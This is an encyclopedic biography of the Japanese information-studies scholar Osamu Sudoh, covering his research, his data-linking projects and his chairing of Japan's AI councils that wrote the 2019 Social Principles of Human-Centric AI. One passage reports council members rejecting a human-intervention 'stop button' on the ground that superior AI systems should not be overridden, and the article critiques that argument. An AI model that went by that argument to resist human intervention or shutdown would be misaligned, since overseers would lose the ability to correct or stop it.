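# Osamu Sudoh: Information Studies Scholar and Chair of Japan's Government AI Councils

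## Academic career and applied research, 1980–2026

Osamu Sudoh (須藤修, born 1955) is a Japanese economist who became a scholar of information studies, a field that covers media, computing and their effects on society. He taught at the University of Tokyo from 1991 to 2020 and then at Chuo, a private university in the same city. His main contribution to AI policy has been chairing two government councils on artificial intelligence, one from 2016 and one from 2018. The second council wrote the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven non-binding principles that Japan published in March 2019.

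The first council sat under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and local government. The second sat under the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, including science and technology policy. Society 5.0 underlies much of this work. It is the government's name for a future society in which AI analyses data from the physical world and the results are used in daily life. *CPS/DXの展開とELSIの在り方*, a set of slides by Sudoh from March 2022, reproduces the Cabinet Office's chart of the idea, in which sensors send readings to the cloud, AI analyses them, and the system sends a suggestion to a person or an instruction to a machine, such as a self-driving car. In the chart's older "information society", people had to find and analyse information themselves. The abbreviation ELSI, for the ethical, legal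 and social issues that a technology raises, also appears throughout his later career.

### From economics to information studies

Most of the dates come from the University of Tokyo's notice on staff who retired in the 2019 academic year, *令和元年度退職教員の紹介*. Sudoh graduated in law and economics from Shizuoka University in March 1980 and began doctoral study in economics at the University of Tokyo. He left in March 1985 after completing his coursework but without a degree, as was common for Japanese doctoral students at the time. He returned to Shizuoka as a lecturer the next month and became an associate professor in November 1986. The University of Tokyo awarded him a doctorate in economics in March 1989.

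In a December 2018 keynote speech, *人間中心の AI社会と人間の進化*, Sudoh recalled that as a graduate student he read almost nothing but philosophy until his supervisor warned him that he would never find a job that way. He then worked hard at economics, which he did not find interesting.

In April 1991 Sudoh moved to the University of Tokyo's newspaper research institute as an associate professor. A year later the university turned it into an institute for "social information", where he became a professor in April 1999. From April 2000 he was a professor in the university's graduate school of information studies, where he stayed for twenty years and served as dean from April 2012 to March 2015. His retirement notice lists one prize, the eleventh Telecommunications Advancement Foundation award, for his 1995 book on overlapping networks.

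He also held outside posts, many of them close to industry. He was a research professor at a laboratory of the telephone company NTT from 1997 to 1999, and a senior fellow at the think tank of Keidanren, the big-business federation, in 2008–2009. From 2013 to 2016 he ran a forum for next-generation broadcasting, which aired the first 4K test broadcasts in June 2014. His last administrative job at Tokyo was heading its centre for research on university education, from 2016 until he retired in March 2020.

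Sudoh continued to work after retiring from the University of Tokyo. According to a speaker's profile from Chuo University (2021), he became a professor in its Faculty of Global Informatics on 1 April 2020, held a specially appointed professorship at Tokyo from the same day, and received Tokyo's emeritus title that June. Chuo opened its ELSI Center in April 2021 with Sudoh as director. Chuo University's *Overview* says the centre's mission is to find the legal system, ethical viewpoints and social conditions for a society that can live alongside AI and other new science.

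In October 2021 he also joined the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a think tank, to lead a programme on why Japan lagged behind other rich countries in "digital transformation", the rebuilding of organisations around data and cloud computing. The foundation's profile of him, *須藤 修* (2022), lists the programme as finished in fiscal 2023. Later slides on the foundation's website set his 1995 definition of creativity beside a *Nature* newsletter of November 2024.

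Chuo University's *Final lecture of Prof. SUDO, a former director of ELSI centeer* (2026) announced that Sudoh would give his final lecture, customary for retiring professors in Japan, on 19 February 2026, on foundation models, AI agents and physical AI. The university's follow-up, *Prof. SUDO, ELSI advisor for MS KUNII PJ, gave his final lecture* (2026), appeared on 20 February but dates the lecture "March 19th", which must be a mistake. Sudoh had already handed over the ELSI Center by the time of the lecture, and Kazutaka Matsuzaki now signs the *Message from the Director*. Both notices still list Sudoh as ELSI adviser to the MS Kunii Project, a research project at the university.

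### Electronic government and the national ID number

Long before AI, Sudoh's work on government concerned paperwork. In the 2000s the state wanted citizens and firms to file their applications online, but few did. MIC's *平成２０年度主要な政策に係る評価書要旨* (2008), a summary of policy evaluations, records a target of half of all applications online by fiscal 2010, with the effort concentrated on 165 procedures, mainly those with more than 100,000 applications a year. Sudoh's publications from these years include a co-edited book on chief information officers (2007) and a chapter with Yumiko Kinoshita (2010) on linking the "back offices" of government behind a single portal. For a family moving house to file one form on one website, the offices behind the site must be able to pass the form along.

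The national ID number, known as My Number, was supposed to help with this. Parliament passed the law for it on 24 May 2013. The Cabinet Secretariat's slide presentation *個人番号カードとマイ・ポータルに関わる最新動向について* (2014) explains that the number lets agencies in different fields, such as tax and welfare, check that their records belong to the same person. Citizens should then have less to fill in and find it easier to prove who they are.

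Sudoh advised the government on how to use My Number. On 8 November 2013, the government's Tax Commission held the first meeting of a discussion group on My Number and tax enforcement. In the minutes, the chairman introduces him as an outside expert who knew both the Japanese scheme and its foreign counterparts (Tax Commission, 2013). His slides, *番号制度と ICTによる社会イノベーション* (Sudoh, 2013), opened with digital democracy and San Francisco's plans for cloud computing and open data rather than tax. The My Number law was already half a year old, so the meeting is evidence that he was regarded as an expert, not that he helped draft the law. He had a similar standing at MIC. The ministry's *ＩＣＴ成長戦略推進会議 構成員* lists him, as dean, on the minister's council for growth through information technology, alongside senior figures from KDDI, Sumitomo and NTT Data.

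From 2013 to 2015, Sudoh headed the main committee on each side of a joint effort by MIC and the health ministry on medical and care records. He described the work in a lecture to Tokyo students, *ビッグデータ・ＡＩ時代の社会情報学* (Sudoh, 2016), using the example of an elderly woman with dementia who is recovering at home from surgery for stomach cancer. She lives first with one daughter and then moves in with the other, in a different city. The doctors, nurses and care managers in the first city share her records on one company's system, and those in the second city use another company's. The committees' remedy was a gateway, a common layer through which the rival systems could exchange records without being replaced. Health officials and the university specified what had to pass through it, and MIC's side built and tested it.

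### A model without data

Sudoh met the same obstacle on a larger scale in his own research. Masaru Kitsuregawa, a computer scientist and friend who later directed the National Institute of Informatics, was leading a project to build a very fast database under the national programme FIRST. He asked Sudoh's team to do something useful for society with it. By 2011 the team had a model of about 60,000 simultaneous equations describing how the economy and the natural environment affect each other.

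"Simultaneous" means the equations must all hold at once. In a model of this kind, household spending may depend on prices, prices on output, output on resources, and those resources on how households behave, so the equations have to be solved together. The team added psychology and the way institutions and norms form. It also included nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, to steer people towards protecting the environment. In the 2018 keynote, Sudoh remarked with some satisfaction that the model had drawn on the work of Richard Thaler and Paul Romer years before they won their Nobel prizes.

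But the team could not run the analysis because it could not get the data. The organizations that held it did not cooperate with one another, clearing copyright took an enormous amount of time, and the files came in incompatible formats. The worst problem was that the same term meant different things in different files. Sudoh pointed out that the American, British and Japanese governments define "unemployment rate" differently, so a model that treats the three figures as equivalent will give wrong answers.

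So there is no result by which to judge the model. The team followed two future laureates, which suggests it chose its reading well, and Sudoh claimed little more than that. But this doesn't show whether the equations were right, and with 60,000 of them there were many chances for error.

The failure convinced Sudoh that groundwork matters. The United States had long had a National Information Exchange Model, a shared set of definitions that lets agencies understand one another's records. Japan's economy ministry and its information technology agency were trying to build a counterpart, and Sudoh said he was part of that work, which earns a scholar no academic credit. He told his audience that Japan was like a body that does all its thinking in the head and has no muscle in its legs, because it talked a great deal about AI and data science but neglected the preparation both depend on.

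### Two million medical claims in Chiba

The city of Chiba, east of Tokyo, could supply the large set of records, in one format and from one owner, that the model had lacked. Its mayor, Toshihito Kumagai, wanted to hold down medical spending, which Sudoh put at 250 billion yen a year, and needed to know where prevention would help most. The city and Sudoh's laboratory started work together in July 2014. The records were claims under the city's public health insurance, about two million a year for some 260,000 insured residents. A personal-information board and the university's ethics committee approved the study.

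Yasuyuki Muradate, a lecturer in the laboratory, did the analysis and described the method in *ネットワーク理論による疾病データの可視化* (2015). Each claim lists a main diagnosis followed by others. Muradate counted how many claims in 2014 showed each pair of main and second diagnoses. In a square table with diseases along both sides, he entered a 1 if the pair appeared on at least 100 claims and a 0 otherwise. This table is an adjacency matrix, which software can draw as a network with a dot for each disease and a line for each 1. He got the idea from economists, who do the same with tables of which industries buy from which.

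The first map, of 120 diseases, was too crowded to read. Muradate dropped childbirth, dental problems, viral diseases, tumours and some others, which left 49 diseases. High blood pressure was at the centre, with lines to 41 other diseases. Diabetes came next with 34, followed by inflammation of the stomach and duodenum with 33.

The finding that Sudoh liked to talk about came from further maps, which the laboratory drew only from claims flagged for a particular lifestyle disease. On the diabetes map Alzheimer's disease lay close by. Sudoh also reported strong links between Alzheimer's and liver disease and between Alzheimer's and heart disease, and almost none with the kidneys. He connected this to research in which sugar metabolism goes wrong a decade or more before Alzheimer's symptoms appear, and to a TED talk by the neuroscientist and novelist Lisa Genova on diabetes, blood pressure and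 obesity as risk factors. (One detail is muddled. The transcript of the speech has him citing a disorder of sugar metabolism where his slide names a disorder of blood fats.)

Muradate was clear that the method shows which diseases occur together and cannot identify causes. Diabetes, heart disease and Alzheimer's all become more common with age, so they would share claims even if none had any effect on the others. The cut-off of 100 takes no account of how common each disease is, so a very common one such as high blood pressure will have many lines on the map simply because so many people have it. The cut-off also applies to claims rather than people. Clinics in Japan bill by the month, so nine patients with the same two diagnoses who go every month are enough to draw a line. The oldest group in the maps by age that Sudoh showed his students is 70 to 74, because residents move to a separate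 insurance scheme at 75, and most people with Alzheimer's are older than that.

City officials wanted to see the path from diabetes to kidney failure, which doctors know well. But when Muradate had the software sort the 49 diseases into clusters, it grouped diabetes with eye diseases and put kidney failure elsewhere. Since the method can miss a well-known connection, the closeness of diabetes and Alzheimer's on another of its maps is little more than a reason to look further. Muradate said the next step was to follow illnesses over time and see which comes first.

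In the keynote, Sudoh made a stronger claim than his colleague's caveat allows, calling high blood pressure the root of every illness. He said he had advised the city to promote diet and exercise to combat it. That advice is sound, but it does not depend on the network.

### VoiceTra

Sudoh came closest to solving the data problem with VoiceTra, a free phone app that translates speech. Researchers at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state laboratory, built the technology. Sudoh again served as chair, this time of a council founded in December 2014 to bring in the companies and public bodies that would use it. The council had 141 members in May 2016 and 189 by September 2018, including telephone companies, manufacturers, railways, hospitals and local governments. Executives of NTT and Panasonic served as his deputies.

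The app uses a server to turn the speaker's voice into text, translate the text, and read the translation aloud. Each stage is trained on a corpus, a large collection of annotated sentences, and the members' role was to help supply this data. The discount chain Don Quijote, for instance, has foreign customers speaking many languages at its tills, and Sudoh described collecting what they said to improve the translations.

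In 2017 NICT replaced its older statistical method with neural networks. It then tested translation between Japanese and English on 300 sentences of the kind foreign visitors might need, and counted how often the translation conveyed the meaning. Sudoh's February 2018 slide gives 86.8% for taxi rides, 87.4% for shopping and 94.4% for disaster warnings. In one example, the old system had turned a statement that passengers cannot take reserved taxis into a garbled question, while the new one translated it correctly. Sudoh told his audience that VoiceTra was about level with Google in English and ahead of it in Chinese and Korean, at 95%.

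These figures are now out of date, and they were unreliable even then. NICT was evaluating its own work, and it used only about a hundred sentences for each setting, too few to make the gap between taxis and shopping meaningful. Adoption is better evidence that the app was useful. By the time of the 2022 slides, Tokyo Metro had put it in all 170 stations it ran, and police in Okayama were using it to give directions and take reports of lost property. The app handled 31 languages, ten of them well enough for travel conversation, and the council aimed to have simultaneous interpretation ready for the 2025 world exposition in Osaka.

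Elsewhere, linking data had become little easier. The same slides from Sudoh list six obstacles to linking Japan's data in 2022. Four had stopped his economic model eleven years earlier: data holders that do not work together, copyright, and incompatible formats and definitions. He had added the protection of personal data and the computing speed that very large datasets require.

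## His theory of networks and human creativity

For most of his career Sudoh has worked on the theoretical question of how a society produces a new order out of an old one. His answer is based on self-organization, the capacity of a system to produce a new order through interaction among its parts and with its surroundings. The term appears in the title of his 1989 doctoral thesis, which the National Diet Library's catalogue lists as 資本主義経済における相互作用と自己組織化の論理 ("the logic of interaction and self-organization in the capitalist economy"). His prize-winning 1995 book, 複合的ネットワーク社会 ("a society of overlapping networks"), is about people and the networks they belong to. In 2018 he applied the same ideas to AI. His 2022 Tokyo Foundation profile still lists the self-organization of social systems among his research interests, along with machine learning and data science.

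The books he edited in between are more practical. One from 2003, edited with Hiroshi Deguchi, is on the organizing principles of digital society, and the 2007 book is about chief information officers, who run an organization's computing. *Digital Economy and Social Design* (2005), a collection in English, is closer to the theory. Its chapters range from technological change in the Japanese economy between 1970 and 2002 to websites where citizens and local officials talk to each other. One chapter connects knowledge networks with sustainable development. According to the publisher's description, people should use information technology to boost innovation and then apply the results to environmental problems and unequal opportunity.

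Sudoh gave students an example of this in a lecture, *Information Explosion and the Creation of a New Network Society* (2007), using diagrams he had made in 1995 from a United Nations University project on zero emissions. A brewery throws away protein-rich solid waste. If the brewery is connected to cattle and fish farms, the waste becomes feed. Sudoh thought companies' worldwide trading networks could form such groups fairly easily if governments steered investment with taxes and subsidies.

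### Why technology does not develop by itself

The fullest recent statement of the theory is *人工知能がもたらす社会的インパクトと人間の共進化* (2018), a paper on the social impact of AI and human co-evolution. Sudoh wrote it for MIC's policy journal while chairing both councils. It discusses ideas behind the MIC council's "Wisdom Network Society", but he presents the argument as his own.

Sudoh says early on that he is not a technological determinist, someone who thinks that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. He borrows his alternative from Michael Piore and Charles Sabel's *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984), which argues that technology alternates between periods of variety and periods of uniformity. At a branching point, several technologies compete with the dominant one, and different regions and countries take different paths. Then one technology fits the conditions particularly well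 and pushes the others out.

A dominant technology stays in place partly for financial reasons. Once a company has spent heavily on equipment and know-how for one technology, its managers are reluctant to pay for another. Their rivals would rather copy the leader than risk failing with something new. The technology can stay dominant for a long time, until a change in markets, politics or institutions makes the alternatives cheap enough to try again.

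Sudoh explains the AI boom of the 2010s in the same way. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, took off when global networks, large amounts of data, cloud computing and the right market structure were all in place. He credits a 2014 paper by Geoffrey Hinton as a major trigger, though most histories start in 2012, when Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest. By the same reasoning, AI should become harder to redirect as companies spend more on equipment for one approach. Sudoh does not draw that conclusion in the paper, but it seems to me the most useful one for policymakers.

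### Order from disturbance

In Sudoh's theory, self-organization explains how a society moves from one arrangement to the next. He cites the physicist Hermann Haken and the biologist Stuart Kauffman for the concept, but he relies most on the French economist Jacques Attali, who wrote about "noise" in 1975. Attali used the word to mean anything that disturbs a system's existing order. He argued that in a system with many specialised parts, noise can give rise to new forms of organization and make the system capable of more.

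Attali held that a completely closed system cannot reorganize itself, because change begins when noise enters from outside through an opening. The effects spread inwards, and the parts have to adjust to one another until they settle into a new order. Sudoh sees a new technology as one of the most powerful disturbances of this kind. The gateway for medical records that his committees designed would be an example. Once hospital doctors can see what care workers write about a patient at home, they may plan discharges differently, and the care workers will then have to adjust too.

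The weakness of the theory is that many disturbances only do damage. Haken and Kauffman had mathematical models for working out when order appears. Sudoh adopts the concept without the mathematics, so his version can describe a reorganization afterwards but cannot be used to predict whether a particular shock will lead to a better order, a worse one or disorder.

### Three kinds of action

Sudoh then turns from systems to the people in them, and divides what they do into purposive, conforming and creative action.

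Purposive action, which Sudoh also calls optimizing, is the efficient use of given means to reach a given end. Schools and employers have given it so much weight in judging ability because it is easy to measure. Sudoh thinks deep learning is best at this kind of action, so he expects AI to replace people in some settings that call for it. His examples are chatbots that sell goods or answer enquiries, self-driving trucks, and machines that take X-rays and blood samples.

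Conforming action follows the norms of a group, such as a workplace, a school class, a family or a village. People who break the norms lose the group's trust and may be shut out. Sudoh places teaching, care work and social work in this category because they need the compassion and passion that the investor Kai-Fu Lee contrasted with AI's skill at optimizing. He expects AI to take over the parts of these jobs that can be optimized while people do the rest.

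This category is awkward because compassion and conformity can conflict. A nurse who lets a dying patient's family stay past visiting hours, for example, shows compassion by breaking a norm. Sudoh's prediction about care work depends on compassion, and would be just as plausible if he had left group norms out of the category.

In creative action, a person connects information from different areas of life and also changes how they connect it. They question the ends and means that purposive action takes for granted, as well as the unspoken norms behind conforming action, and try to create new ones. Sudoh says that only a limited number of people have so far been able to act this way, and only to some extent. He hopes that people can use AI and networks as tools to make creative action central to social life.

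The connecting part has a well-known precedent in economics. In his 2016 lecture to Tokyo students, Sudoh quoted Joseph Schumpeter's definition of innovation as combining resources in new ways. The lecture also included a report by an earlier MIC study group, which he also chaired, that named creativity, management and hospitality as features of the work that would be left to people. The group's list resembles his own division.

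### A, B and the network they share

Sudoh begins his explanation of creative action with individuality. In his view, people differ from one another because each takes part in several areas of life and fits them together in a particular way. He credits the idea to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who published it in 1890.

His diagram shows two people, A and B, who both belong to network 1. Each also belongs to networks that the other does not. They pick up different information in those networks, combine it, and bring it into network 1, which gains energy and moves towards a new order. The same happens in their other networks.

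Suppose that network 1 in the diagram is a neighbourhood association that mostly organizes festivals. A is a nurse who knows that elderly people come into hospital with heatstroke every August. B belongs to a club of amateur programmers and knows how to build a cheap temperature sensor. Neither the hospital nor the club would have thought of putting sensors in the homes of elderly neighbours, but the association might, and this would give it a new purpose. A can take the idea back to the hospital, and B can take a new problem back to the club.

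If A and B belonged to no other networks, they would know only what the association told them and would have nowhere else to go if they disliked how it was run. Whoever controlled the information could make the decisions. Sudoh thinks closed networks turn into hierarchies in this way, as a few members gain most of the information and authority, the others lose their autonomy, and creative action ends early. He considers this a constant danger, and his remedy is overlapping networks, in which people keep their independence because they don't belong wholly to any one network.

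Good evidence supports part of this, although Sudoh does not cite it. The American sociologist Ronald Burt, in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), asked managers at a large electronics company how to improve its supply chain. Senior managers rated the answers, and the better ideas tended to come from people who discussed their work with colleagues in other groups. But Burt's research also suggests a problem for Sudoh, because people who connect separate groups gain an advantage over others, and overlapping membership can therefore create a new elite of go-betweens. Sudoh's own posts in universities, ministries and industry show how much one person can do from such a position.

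The overlap also has to bring in something different, since someone may belong to ten online groups and hear the same opinions in all of them. Sudoh's slides *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成* (2025), on advanced generative AI and training people to work with it, cite research by Kazutoshi Sasahara and colleagues on how echo chambers form faster when social media users influence one another and unfollow those they disagree with. Unfollowing can close off a person's network without changing the number of groups they belong to.

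### Co-evolution

Sudoh uses "co-evolution" to mean that people develop new abilities by working with AI, and in tension with it. He does not think this will happen automatically. People have to learn to see their own point of view as one among several, to reflect on what they do, and to change. He calls this an ability to organize oneself, applying to individuals a concept he had used for the capitalist economy in 1989.

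Sudoh's theory draws partly on philosophy. He takes from Martin Heidegger the view that people find themselves in circumstances they did not choose but can still project themselves towards different possibilities. He also cites Ernst Cassirer on how mathematics came to accept more than one geometry, which fits Sudoh's wish for students to learn that there are several valid ways of knowing. His proposal for a new curriculum follows from this.

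*Human-AI Coevolution (Abstract Reprint)* (2025) uses "co-evolution" differently, defining it as humans and algorithms continuously influencing each other. For example, a recommendation system affects what people choose, their choices become training data, and the retrained system affects their next choices. This definition doesn't require people to become wiser. Sudoh hopes that tension with AI will improve people's abilities, but he phrases this as a question in the 2018 paper and gives no evidence for it.

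Sudoh has kept this idea in his recent work. His latest edited book, *Data Analysis Impact on Social System and Social Sciences* (2025), ends with his chapter "Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Coevolution of Humans", according to a bookseller's contents list. Chuo University's *English-Language Book Edited by Professor Osamu Sudoh (Faculty of Global Informatics) Published* (2026) describes the contents differently, but it also mentions reflections on AI and human creativity.

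### Is deep learning bad at creativity?

In the 2018 paper, Sudoh wrote that deep learning is poor at creativity and strategy because both require handling relationships in many dimensions at once. He thought it could still be a useful tool for creative people.

He was already wrong about strategy when he wrote it. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that combined deep learning with a search through possible moves, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Sudoh's explanation has not held up either, because AlphaFold 3, a deep learning system that predicts how proteins, DNA and other molecules fit together, performs a task that involves handling a great many relationships at once. In the 2025 slides he praised AlphaFold 3 and saw in it the start of a biology based on self-organization and interaction between levels. He also expected the next language models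 to combine intuition with logic and come closer to human thinking.

Mathematics is a better test of creativity. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

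Human guidance explains even less of what OpenAI did in October. "New Math from OpenAI" (Mowshowitz, October 2026) describes how the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts over a sign error.

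The proof falls short of creative action as Sudoh defines it, because Bernhard Riemann set the goal in 1859 and neither Alpöge nor Claude had to question it. But it does not fit purposive action either, which applies given means to a given end, because for more than 160 years nobody had the means. Sudoh's scheme does not properly account for inventing a new way to reach an old goal, which is a large part of what scientists do.

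Elsewhere, Sudoh defines creativity less strictly. The paper quotes Rita Colwell, a former head of the US National Science Foundation, who told new graduate students at the University of Tokyo in 2013 that the most exciting research happens where knowledge from one field answers questions in another. Sudoh says this is exactly what he means by creativity. But the questions Colwell describes already exist, and if answering them counts as creativity, a machine can be creative without questioning a goal.

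The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes transforming a concept from combining unlike ideas and from exploring the possibilities within a concept, as Shigeru Kobayashi summarised in a June 2026 talk, *生成AI時代における変革的創造性の再考*. Solving a famous problem can involve a great deal of combining and exploring. But Sudoh's stricter definition requires something closer to transformation, and it applies to social goals and norms as well as ideas.

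There is less evidence on choosing the goal. The 2025 slides cite an experiment by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024), in which expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than those from human researchers. But the experimenters chose the topics, and the reviewers judged proposals that nobody had yet tried. The mathematics results don't settle the matter either, because a model given a list of problems doesn't have to assess whether they are worth solving. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request rejects a goal, but usually because its developer trained it to follow certain norms, which in Sudoh's terms is closer to conforming.

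So his claim holds only in a much narrower form. AI can find new means to ends that people have set, and these results don't show whether it can question those ends. The slides define creativity as a feature of human activity, which would exclude machines whatever they did, but that is a choice of words and not evidence about deep learning. An AI system might well suggest a better purpose for the neighbourhood association, but A, B and their neighbours would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

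## Chairing Japan's two government AI councils

Sudoh chaired MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society, which wrote guidance for the people who build and use AI. He also chaired the Cabinet Office's Human-Centric AI Council, which wrote principles for society as a whole, and above all for the government itself.

### Guidelines for developers and users

MIC set up its Conference in October 2016 to continue the work of a study group that Sudoh had chaired earlier that year. Its members were mostly academics, in fields from engineering to law, with some people from technology companies and consumer groups. The "network" in the name refers to AI systems connected to one another, a natural concern for a telecommunications ministry. The MIC minister, Sanae Takaichi, had already given the other G7 countries a list of eight possible principles for AI development at a meeting in Takamatsu in April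 2016.

In July 2017 the Conference published draft guidelines for AI developers as a starting point for international discussion. The guidelines contain nine principles: collaboration (making systems work together), transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability.

Controllability means that people can still supervise an AI system and stop it. The draft encourages developers to test a system in a closed setting, such as a laboratory, before releasing it, and to check that a person or another trustworthy AI system can monitor it, shut it down, disconnect it from the network or repair it.

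Safety concerns harm to life, body or property, particularly harm caused by a machine's motors and other parts that act on the world. A developer can make the machine itself less dangerous, for example by limiting the force of a robot's arm, or add a protective device such as an automatic brake. If a system has to choose what to protect in an accident, its developer should explain the reasoning to users. A slow, light delivery robot could be fairly safe without being controllable, because it might do little damage even after its operator lost contact with it.

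The Conference's 2018 report described a more distant future, a "Wisdom Network Society". Sudoh's study group had introduced the phrase in 2016 for a society where people live alongside connected AI systems, and where data and knowledge move freely and safely enough for people to combine them to solve problems. The concept resembles Sudoh's own idea of overlapping networks, but a committee agreed on the text, so the resemblance doesn't prove that he wrote it.

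In August 2019 the Conference added guidelines for AI users, with ten principles. Several repeat the developers' list, and the new ones include proper use, data quality, fairness, and human dignity and autonomy. Users need their own guidance because an AI system can change after it is sold. For example, a hospital that retrains a diagnostic program on its own records may introduce errors that the developer had no chance to find.

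### How the seven principles came about

The Human-Centric AI Council first met in May 2018. It had more than twenty members, including executives and researchers from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and the AI company Preferred Networks, a doctor from the Japan Medical Association, and the head of a group that works on technology for older people. Koichi Hori, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, had just returned from a UNESCO meeting where half the participants were women, and said that the council had too many men.

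The vice-chair was Hiroaki Kitano, who ran Sony's computer science laboratory and led an AI task force at the business federation Keidanren. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 2 October 2018, he proposed separating principles for society from principles for developers, because many organizations had already published the latter. Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, added in November that the MIC Conference had spent a year or two on rules for development and use. The council therefore kept its section on development and use short.

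The council published a draft of the principles on 27 December 2018 and took public comments from 15 January to 14 February 2019. In February the government re-established the council under a ministerial body chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, so that the principles could become the position of the whole government. The minutes of 28 February record 115 comments, 92 of them from ten companies and other organizations. Sudoh was absent that day, and Kitano chaired the meeting. The members left the final wording to Sudoh and Kitano, and the ministerial body adopted the text on 29 March.

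The seven principles are:

1. Human-centric: the use of AI must not infringe basic human rights, and people decide how to use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should have an equal chance to learn about AI, mathematics and data science.
3. Privacy: nobody should use personal data in ways that harm a person's freedom, dignity or equality.
4. Security: society should weigh AI's benefits against its risks and avoid depending on one or a few systems.
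5. Fair competition: no country or company should exploit a concentration of AI resources to gather data unfairly or dominate others.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI must not lead to unjust discrimination, and people should get suitable explanations of how others use it.
7. Innovation: researchers and companies should work across borders and fields, and government should reform rules that get in the way.

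Sudoh did some of the editing himself. He told the December meeting that he had received a member's changes to the innovation principle at three that morning and had sent back a note of which ones to accept by about six. In the first principle, which referred to rights guaranteed by "the constitution", he had added "of Japan" to make clear which one. Kitano objected that this could be too narrow if the concept of human rights expanded, and Sudoh said he had had the same doubt. The final text follows a suggestion from Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, to refer to "the constitution and international norms", which would let readers in each country think of their own constitution.

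At the February meeting the members also considered an electronics industry association's request that people be able to intervene in an AI system's decisions. An official pointed out that the European Union's draft ethics guidelines had a similar idea, a stop button. The members turned the request down. Kitano argued that where a system is reliably better than people, letting them intervene could mean accepting avoidable deaths, and Hori gave the example of aircraft avoiding a collision. Their position differs from the MIC draft of 2017, in which human supervision and shutdown are central to controllability. Kitano's argument also assumes that someone has already shown the system to be better, but a stop button is most useful when that judgement is wrong.

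### Sudoh and the sixth principle

The principle on fairness, accountability and transparency was among the hardest for the council to draft. In October Takao Nitta, the official presenting the outline, admitted that the council had discussed these subjects in little depth. Ohya said the priority was to protect people from unjust decisions based on their data. Sudoh illustrated this with the Chicago police, who used data analysis to predict crime. A television documentary had shown them repeatedly checking on a man who had done nothing. Sudoh had been out with the Chicago police and said he could understand both the criticism and the behaviour of a force that had lost hundreds of officers. He wanted the council to put the problem in writing. The final principle forbids unjust discrimination in general terms and does not mention policing.

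In November 2018 the discussion moved to explanations. A stand-in for NEC's member said standards bodies were starting to use "explainability" for an account an ordinary person can follow, and "transparency" for records that let an expert work out what really happened. Sudoh asked for more discussion of what each audience needs, according to the minutes of 6 November. A person refused a loan might want a brief reason, while an investigator would want the system's logs.

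The December draft called for data to be as complete and fair as possible, and for suitable explanations of how an AI system operates. Shinichi Urakawa, of the insurer Sompo Japan, said the data requirement would stop most companies from building AI, because real data always have gaps. Yutaka Kidawara of NICT, the laboratory that developed VoiceTra, worried that a speech recognition system that handled one dialect would have to handle them all. He suggested judging fairness by what a system is designed to do. Sudoh thought this would remove many of the doubts.

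On explanations, Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks thought the operation of a system too detailed a matter for a statement of principles. Hiroshi Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, doubted that anyone could explain it intelligibly. Sudoh answered with some history. He said that accountability comes from accounting and originally meant a lord's right to inspect the books of his estate. Democracy turned this round, and citizens could now tell those in power to "show us the books". In his view an AI developer could meet the requirement in roughly the way a government department satisfies auditors, without handing over detailed technical data. (In the transcript he contrasts accountability with "reliability", which he calls a legal concept. He must have meant "liability".)

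Auditors can check a department's spending without knowing what each clerk was thinking, and it might be possible to check an AI system in much the same way. But auditors have staff and a legal right to see the books, and the sixth principle does not give anyone either.

As a solution, Ohya proposed that companies explain how they make sure a system's results are appropriate, instead of how the system works inside, and the final text requires this. In February, Fujitsu and a software industry group still considered the word "must" too strong, but the officials kept it.

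According to the minutes of 13 December 2018, Sudoh singled out the privacy and fairness principles as especially important for the public and for relations with other countries, and said of both, "let's work on them a bit more". Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, had complained that the privacy principle went further than European law, while Urakawa said his own company was adopting rules close to the European ones. Sudoh asked both to help the drafters revise it. So he organized the compromise, and other members provided most of the wording.

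### The OECD and UNESCO

Sudoh and Hirano were Japan's members of the expert group that prepared the OECD's principles on AI. Hirano attended the first meeting in September 2018, and Sudoh went to Paris for the second on 12 November, where the experts talked for eight or nine hours. The group met again at MIT in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. The OECD adopted its recommendation in May 2019, and the G20, chaired by Japan, endorsed principles drawn from it in June.

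The Japanese texts may have influenced the OECD principles, but the evidence is inconclusive. Hirano reported that the OECD group's chairman had thanked Japan for its contribution, and Sudoh that an MIT member had called the Cabinet Office council's work "excellent". Hori said that Canadians and Europeans she had met knew MIC's reports well. These accounts show that foreign experts had read the Japanese work and were polite about it, but they all come from Japanese participants reporting to their own council. The dates are better evidence, because MIC had taken its list to the G7 two years before the OECD group met. Transparency, safety, security and accountability are in both the MIC draft and the OECD principles, but many companies and institutes had published similar lists by 2018, so the overlap can't show where the OECD got its ideas.

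The OECD's influence on Japan's outline is easier to trace than the reverse. In November a member pointed out that the outline left out trust, one of the OECD's two main themes, and Sudoh agreed to add it. After Paris he told the council that the OECD draft had more on governance and on encouraging industry, and that their own draft should have more on both.

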